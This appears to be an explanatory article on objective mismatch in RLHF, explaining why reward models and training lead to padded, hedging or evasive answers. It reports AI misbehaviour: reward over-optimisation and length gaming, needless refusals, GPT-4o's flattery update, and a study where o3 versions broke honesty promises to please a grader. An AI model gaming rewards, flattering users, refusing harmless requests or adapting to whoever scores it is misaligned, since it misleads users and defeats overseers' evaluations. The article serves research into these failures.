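# Objective mismatch in RLHF and its link to verbose and evasive answers

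## How a language model is trained from people's choices between answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time, to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to define in rules, such as clarity or tact, because people who cannot define a helpful answer can often still pick the more helpful of two.

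Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method's modern form to work in 2017 on agents that played Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. The recipe that became standard came from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on requests that customers had typed. Raters, whom developers pay to compare answers, preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The same paper reported that InstructGPT could still "give long hedging answers to simple questions".

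### The three stages

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A short answer reads, "Six minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water." A padded answer praises the question, remarks that eggs are a popular breakfast in many countries, gives the same correct time in its third paragraph and closes by wishing the user a delicious meal.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A model that has only learned to predict web text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, and might follow the egg question with more questions about eggs. Developers therefore train it to reproduce good answers to sample prompts. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote many of these answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. A contractor given the egg question might well have written the short answer. The resulting model usually answers in the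 same way, but it still spreads its probability over many possible responses. In this example, it gives the short answer 80% of the time and the padded one 20%, ignoring all others. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, for the third stage.

In the second stage people choose between answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields up to 36 pairs. From such pairs developers fit the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

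$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two responses, *r* is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. A response wins half of its comparisons against one with an equal reward, about 73% if its reward is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

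The reward model's loss, the quantity that its training makes as small as possible, follows directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here φ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, 𝒟 is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the response the rater chose, *y_l* is the one the rater rejected, and 𝔼 is an average over the set. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the other. Suppose a rater picks the padded egg answer, perhaps because it looks more thorough. If the reward model scores the short answer one point higher, the loss on this pair is 1.31. Training moves the scores toward the padded answer, and the loss falls to 0.31 when that answer leads by one point. Raters may disagree,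 and if 73 in 100 pick the padded answer, the average loss is lowest when it leads by about one point. The reward then reflects how often raters chose the answer, and the loss doesn't take their reasons into account.

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers also split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups with 72% accuracy, and the choices of raters in the remaining group with 70% accuracy.

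The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to pursue this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

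In this formula π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and 𝒟 is now the set of prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that were improbable under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to the text on which the reward model was fitted. Outside that range the scores may be poor measures of quality, and further training can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while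 true quality stalls and then falls.

How much β matters is easy to work out, because the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy π* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward; *Z*(*x*) only makes the results add up to one. In the egg example, the padded answer has a 20% probability under the reference model and leads by one point of reward. Its probability rises to 40% with β at 1, to 65% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. A policy trained to the optimum under a weak penalty would therefore give nearly every user an answer that about a quarter of raters had rejected.

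No person judges responses during this stage. InstructGPT's third stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. If the policy produces an even longer answer to the egg question, with a paragraph on the history of the egg timer, only the reward model scores it. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses and refitting the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through the first stage. At the end, raters compare the finished model with others.

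Even when people judge the answers, they do so on behalf of the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could only infer from them what the user wanted. The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation also each have a separate measure of success. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the gap that arises when developers assume that these measures agree.

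### Algorithms for the last stage

Text is made of discrete tokens, each a word or part of a word, so developers cannot improve a response by adjusting it gradually towards a higher reward. Instead, they sample responses and make the better ones more probable. Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Lambert explains that PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the outcome minus this prediction. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A token stops contributing to the step once its probability has moved in the intended direction beyond a set band around its old value, which limits the change.

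Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, does not use the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two short egg answers score 0.5 and two padded ones score 1.5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the short answers get an advantage of −1 and the padded ones +1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in a padded answer the good wishes at the end get as much credit as the "six minutes" that answers the question.

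Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. They solve the formula for the best policy for the reward, which comes out as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and the loss on a single pair becomes:

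$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s(y_l) - s(y_w)}\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss with *s* in place of the learned reward, and training lowers its average over all the pairs. Training on the egg pair now raises the ratio of the padded answer's probability to the short one's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it uses the same raters' choices and makes the same assumption about what those choices mean.

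### One action or many

Reinforcement learning rewards actions, and a written response can be divided into actions in more than one way. The single-action framing, technically called a contextual bandit, treats the whole response as one action that earns one reward and ends the episode. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment this way.

The token-level framing treats each token as a separate action, which the policy chooses based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The algorithm must then determine which parts of the response led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

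Many systems combine two framings, treating each token as an action in some respects and the whole answer as a single action in others. In Stiennon and colleagues' setup, each time step was one token, but the reward model scored only the finished summary, and early tokens counted as much as late ones. Ouyang and colleagues treated the whole answer as a single action but applied the KL penalty to each token. Researchers disagree about which framing works better.

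### Training on checkable rewards

Developers once did little besides RLHF after training a model on web text. Lambert now describes three kinds of later training: supervised fine-tuning, a kind made up mainly of RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third kind, a program replaces the reward model. It compares a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The name dates from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach famous in early 2025. Because such a check is harder to exploit than a learned score, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training.

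Current recipes combine checkable rewards with preference-based ones. DeepSeek, for example, finished R1 with a round of reinforcement learning that used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one. Whether an explanation is clear, or longer than its reader wants, is still a matter of preference, unlike a sum, which a program can check.

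### Verbosity and evasive answers

Verbosity, or padding, is length that adds nothing the user needs. A cook who asks why an egg white sets before the yolk wants several sentences, and a six-word reply would be too short. Stiennon and colleagues similarly noted that whether a longer summary is better depends on how the reader weighs brevity against coverage. Their models had learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave their larger model over supervised training alone. That figure does not measure how much of the extra length was padding.

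An evasive answer avoids the question. It can do so in four ways, each of which the egg question can illustrate:

- Needless refusal turns down a harmless request: "I can't give instructions for soft-boiled eggs, because undercooked food may cause illness."
- Deflection moves to another subject: "Have you considered poached eggs? They make a wonderful brunch."
- Excessive hedging buries an answer under doubts that the facts do not warrant: "Possibly six minutes, though it could be otherwise, and you may wish to consult a chef."
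- Vagueness replies without committing to anything that the user could act on: "Boil it for a suitable time, until it is done to your taste."

An evasive answer can also be verbose, as when a refusal runs to three paragraphs. Lambert and Calandra list verbosity, self-doubt, refusals and hedging among the known faults of ChatGPT in 2023. Needless refusals were especially prominent in chat models that year, but Lambert reports that they have since become less prominent.

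A model is sometimes right to refuse, such as when a user asks how long to leave eggs in the sun to make a flatmate ill. It is also right to hedge when the evidence is unsettled, and to ask a question when the request is ambiguous. To judge whether a response is evasive, a rater therefore has to know what the user wanted and whether the model could properly have provided it. Raters may not be able to learn either from comparing two responses.

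## The view that the parts of training are wrongly assumed to agree

Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling*, a 2023 position paper revised in 2024, that developers wrongly treat success in one part of training as a sign of success in the next. Developers assume that an accurate reward model indicates a good policy, and that a rising reward indicates good results in the final evaluation. Padding, hedging and needless refusals can then appear even though every stage seemed to go well.

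### The origin of the term

The phrase "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a dynamics model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and a controller uses the predictions to plan. The model is trained to give high probability to the transitions the agent has recorded, while the controller is meant to earn a high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better prediction brings better control by training 1,000 dynamics models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated running animal. On data from expert runs, the models that predicted better tended to earn more reward. On data that covered the whole range of situations, there was no clear trend.

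The same researchers then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's prediction score rose slightly. The controller's plans under the two models looked alike except at one moment, and an error at one moment barely changes an average over many predictions. As a partial remedy, the researchers gave more weight to predictions near the expert's path. This helped when training data were scarce, but it requires already knowing a good path.

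In RLHF the reward model takes the place of the dynamics model, but the comparison is imperfect because a chat model has no true reward. Lambert and colleagues could use the true reward in a pole-balancing task to measure how far prediction accuracy diverged from control performance. Developers of chat models have to estimate quality with evaluations, which have their own faults.

### Three causes and three links

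Lambert and Calandra name three causes of the mismatch. Developers treat a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. Developers' evaluations cover too little of what people later do with the model. Developers also assume that the scores from a reward model fitted to raters' choices are suitable to maximise.

The paper then considers each pair of parts. With the reward model and the policy, the danger is that training can easily raise the reward for the wrong reasons. Developers of large models often use extra compute to look for "stable" runs, in which the reward keeps going up, and Lambert and Calandra think this makes a mismatch more likely. They expect the fastest progress on this pair because the work is mostly engineering.

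The reward model may not match the evaluation if the reward doesn't measure what the finished model is for. Reward models typically agree with at most 60 to 75% of the choices that developers hold back for testing. Lambert and Calandra think 100% agreement is impossible and call for research into what causes the shortfall.

They judge that the link between the policy and evaluation contributes least to the problem, but the problem is easiest to see there because developers can plot reward against other scores during training. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture for his course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example from 2023, when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models reported that DPO improved their results with human judges but worsened them on benchmarks.

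Lambert and Calandra explain padding mainly by the first of these links. The reward model overvalues phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, so the policy learns to use them because they raise its reward. If raters tended to choose answers about eggs that warned about undercooked yolks, the policy might learn to add the warning to an answer about hard-boiled eggs.

### Schulman's chain of approximations

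Much of this argument builds on a talk by John Schulman (2023), then at OpenAI. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* describes RLHF as "a chain of approximations". A proxy objective is a computable stand-in for something developers care about but can't compute. Raters' judgements stand in for users' satisfaction, and the reward model stands in for the raters' judgements. Each substitution can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

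Lambert credits Schulman with distinguishing three sources of error:

- Approximation error arises when the reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences. It might be unable to tell a thorough egg answer from a padded one.
- Estimation error arises when the reward model fits accidents of its training set. The longer answers might happen to have been the correct ones in the sample.
- Optimisation error arises in training the policy, when it pushes too hard against an imperfect reward.

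Which of these produces which fault is still an open question, according to Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook.

Repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons can correct some of these errors. Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert's report of the talk, gives the example of a policy that has begun to repeat itself. Raters will probably reject the repetitive answers, and the next reward model will learn to score them lower. Lambert and Calandra add that OpenAI used such rounds to reduce evasiveness and verbosity in ChatGPT. The remedy depends on raters disliking the fault, so if they mildly prefer padded answers, another round of comparisons will confirm that preference.

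### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A weak KL penalty magnifies any lead in reward, as the egg example in the first section showed, so even a slight preference can have a large effect. The formula behind this takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over possible responses *y*:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

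The reward *r*(*y*) equals β times the logarithm of exp(*r*(*y*)/β), so both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities in the denominator do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, *Z*, turns them into a set of probabilities, π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, and the objective becomes:

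$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose that raters prefer the padded egg answer to the short one 55% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices exactly puts the padded answer ahead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half. The formula then gives:

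$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{padded})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \Big(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the best policy pads 55% of the time, just as often as raters preferred it. It pads 88% of the time with β at 0.1 and 99% with β at 0.04, because lowering β shrinks the KL penalty but not the reward for padding. Going from padding half the time to always padding raises the average reward by 0.10 and the KL divergence by ln 2, about 0.69. The penalty for that change is therefore 0.69 when β is 1 but less than 0.03 when β is 0.04.

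In this example the reward model has no approximation or estimation error, and the policy has reached the exact optimum of its objective. Yet under a weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the answer that raters only slightly prefer. This supports Lambert and Calandra's view, since each part of training has met its own target. It also makes their accuracy figure of 60 to 75% harder to interpret. A perfect reward model would predict individual choices between these two answers correctly only 55% of the time, because the raters disagree. Low accuracy alone therefore does not show that a reward model is bad.

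The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. If developers multiply both β and every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model gives the reward a natural unit, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers commonly rescale rewards, so the same β may have quite different effects in two projects. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a β of 0.05 in their PPO runs for *RewardBench 2*. If their rewards were in Bradley-Terry units, the best policy in the egg example would pad 98% of the time at that β. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, often after only a few passes over the prompts, so the example shows the direction of the pressure and an upper limit on its effect.

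### Over-optimisation

The egg example assumes a perfect reward model. If the reward model is imperfect, over-optimisation is also a danger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge a policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. As Lambert describes the experiment, this "gold" model labelled the comparisons, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with both the smaller models and the gold model.

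The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and fell more gradually. The same pattern appeared in best-of-*n* sampling, where a model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks one, although reinforcement learning moved the policy about ten times as far in KL divergence. Later work found a similar rise and fall under DPO.

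Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. Lambert points out that an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users want.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a related test in 2022 with people's actual choices. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores rose together at first, but Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This test can detect errors caused by chance features of one half of the data, but not a preference that runs through both. If raters in both halves favoured padding, both reward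 models would score padded answers higher.

The early studies left open how much training a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving the policy further from the reference model brings no more true gain and risks over-optimisation. They proved a version of this for a simplified setting and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. Under this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a tenth.

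During training, the policy drifts away from the kind of responses that raters compared, so more comparisons of that kind may also fail to help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, because of this drift, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Its proposed correction gives more weight to the comparisons that most resemble what the policy now writes. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current responses and led to a higher final reward for the policy, without any new labels.

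Most of these results are limited by their reliance on simulated raters. Interconnects objected to this practice in public research on over-optimisation in 2023, and the 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues still follows it. Such experiments show how a policy comes to score higher with one model and lower with another, but not how soon real users would notice a decline.

### Whether an accurate reward model produces a good policy

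If the parts of training agreed, a reward model that predicted preferences more accurately would produce a better policy. Several groups have tested this since 2024, and whether it holds depends on how developers use the reward model.

Malik, Lambert and colleagues built a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-*n* sampling, in which each model chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the top-scoring reward models, which had been trained from a different base model than the policy, produced much worse policies. The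 researchers concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

Razin and colleagues explain part of the difference. Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences in reward, because the policy changes in proportion to how far a response's reward lies above or below the average. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes. The researchers proved that this can make learning arbitrarily slow. They tested it by compressing the values of the ground-truth reward without changing the ranking. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the true improvement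 had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of the rewards and −0.51 with accuracy on responses from other models. The negative correlation partly reflects the compressed reward model, which the researchers included on purpose, and they caution that the relationship varies with the models compared.

The effect of a reward error also depends on which response receives the wrong reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an error does little harm if the policy almost never writes that response. An error can even help. When a mediocre response is much more likely than an excellent one, the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time, and giving that response too low a reward helps prevent this. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. The researchers trained four small language models against 13 reward models and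 compared accuracy with the true gain. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two scored almost the same on three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy with each, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers then had a stronger model check how often a correct choice rested on an unsound reason, such as preferring a consoling message because it used bullet points.

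| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: correct choices with unsound reasons | RRM-32B: correct choices with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model that scores the consoling message higher because of its bullet points will keep rewarding bullet points even after the policy stops writing consoling messages. The comparison covers only two reward models, which also differ in other ways, so it cannot prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse. But it does show that a policy can get worse while accuracy looks good and reward rises.

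Better benchmarks may close some of the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for particular users. Its scores reportedly track the quality of the resulting policies much more closely than those of other benchmarks do, under both best-of-*n* sampling and PPO.

Fewer controlled tests have examined the link with evaluation, but it failed conspicuously in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, who draws on OpenAI's account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers said it felt wrong, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could have blocked the release.

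### Policies that respond to the grader

In the cases so far, training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, and the policy needs no concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies another possibility, in which a model forms beliefs about the process that scores its outputs (its grader) and acts on those beliefs. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

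The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. In the late version, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to favor the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did. When the documents described a conflict between two other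 parties, with no grader involved, the results changed little over the run.

The run aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. It was not ordinary preference training, so the result does not show that learning from raters' comparisons has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler habits in everyday chat. A model can pad an answer about eggs without any belief about a grader. The finding matters to Lambert and Calandra's argument because an evaluation could easily miss this kind of mismatch, since a model may do well on the evaluation by adapting to whoever is scoring it.

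### Weaknesses of the view

*The Alignment Ceiling* reports no experiments of its own and relies on other people's results and an analogy. Lambert and his co-authors had run experiments in an earlier study, in 2020, which measured how prediction related to control in thousands of models. Later research has supplied much of the missing evidence about the reward model and the policy, but less about the link between the reward and what users want, because Razin and colleagues, Shang and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues all used another reward model as the ground truth.

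"Objective mismatch" is also a broad term. Lambert and Calandra apply it to verbosity, hedging, refusals, ChatGPT's reported "laziness", and even the fact that models in 2023 gave better answers when told to "take a deep breath". These faults may have different causes and need different remedies. Lambert has since changed his emphasis on refusals. In his later chapter he calls it inaccurate to blame the training method for the needless refusals of 2023, and points to the developers' guidelines for collecting data and the balance they wanted between safety and usefulness. The term gives developers a reason to check whether the parts of training agree, but they can't tell from it which part to change.

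DPO provides a partial test of the diagnosis because it does not use a separate reward model. If the gap between reward model and policy were the only problem, DPO should have fixed it, but over-optimisation occurs under DPO as well. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that DPO joins only two of the three parts and leaves the choice of preference data and the evaluation unchanged. DPO may also add a mismatch of its own, according to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). Its training measures each response against the reference model, which is not used when the finished model writes an answer.

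Lambert and Calandra themselves raise the deepest difficulty, which is that the mismatches might exist because human preferences have no formal objective at all. They reply that ChatGPT's success shows the existing objective works well enough to be worth improving. That justifies the research, but it leaves open what the parts of training are supposed to agree on. In the egg example, the 55% who chose the padded answer may have been beginners who found it reassuring, and the 45% may have been people who were already cooking. No single ranking of the two answers would suit both groups, even if the reward model, the policy and the evaluation all agreed.

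## The view that the learned reward overvalues length

A narrower explanation for padding than objective mismatch is that the reward model gives longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help, and the policy pads because that is the easiest way to raise its score. On this view, developers who want shorter answers should work on the reward model and the comparisons used to train it, and changes to the training algorithm will achieve little.

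Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that answers grow longer during RLHF, but most of them treated the growth as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, with people choosing the better answer.
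- Stack contains pairs of answers from the StackExchange technical forums, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. The researchers used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. Nobody chose between them. A language model wrote both, and the rejected reply came from a prompt that asked for something worse, for example with an added instruction to be unhelpful.

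PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward rose in all three cases.

### Comparing answers of equal length

A longer answer may earn more reward because it is better or just because it is longer. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each band. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences:

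$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\Big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\Big)$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers from both models in band *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the barred terms are average rewards in that band. Suppose short egg answers score 0 on average before training and long ones score 1. Training raises both averages by 0.1 and increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The overall average reward then rises from 0.20 to 0.90. Only 0.10 of that 0.70 gain, or one seventh, occurs within the bands, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

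The gain within length bands was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. The researchers therefore repeated the WebGPT comparison with a KL penalty three times as heavy, which kept answers nearer their original length. The share within bands rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

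Some of the sample answers contain padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO it gave seven sentences, covering safety concerns, medical conditions and medication. But sometimes the longer answer was also better. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other three mixtures would not work.

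### Rewarding length alone

The researchers next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length *L*, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried a method with no reinforcement learning, in which the original model wrote eight answers and they kept the longest. Simulated raters, which are language models prompted to choose between two answers, compared the results with answers from the model before PPO. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

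| Dataset | Ordinary PPO | PPO rewarded for length alone | The same without a KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than counting tokens on Stack and RLCD, and only slightly better on WebGPT.

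The other columns imply that the length-only run changed more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the average answer from the length-only run, yet it won only about half its comparisons. Dropping the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, which is improbable under the reference model, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding descriptive detail. If so, the answers won partly because of this detail, which the length reward encouraged only indirectly.

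### Changing the optimiser and changing the reward model

If PPO caused the growth in length, adjusting PPO should stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried four adjustments. They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, excluded answers above a length limit from the updates, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation.

On WebGPT, three of these cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The resulting models won 45 to 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so shortening the answers reduced their quality only slightly. But in every run that trained successfully, on all three datasets, answers were still longer than before PPO and the reward was lower than under ordinary PPO. Length also accounted for about the same share of the gain as before, so restraining it did little to increase the reward gained in other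 ways. Training failed on two of the three datasets with the length penalty and on two with the omission of long answers.

They also found that the reward models' scores correlated with length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people's choices 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a rule of always picking the longer answer.

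One remedy was to balance the data by length. The researchers discarded pairs until the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter, and they did the same for every other difference in length. Another remedy was to add pairs in which a rejected answer to the question is labeled better than a good answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to favor relevant answers.

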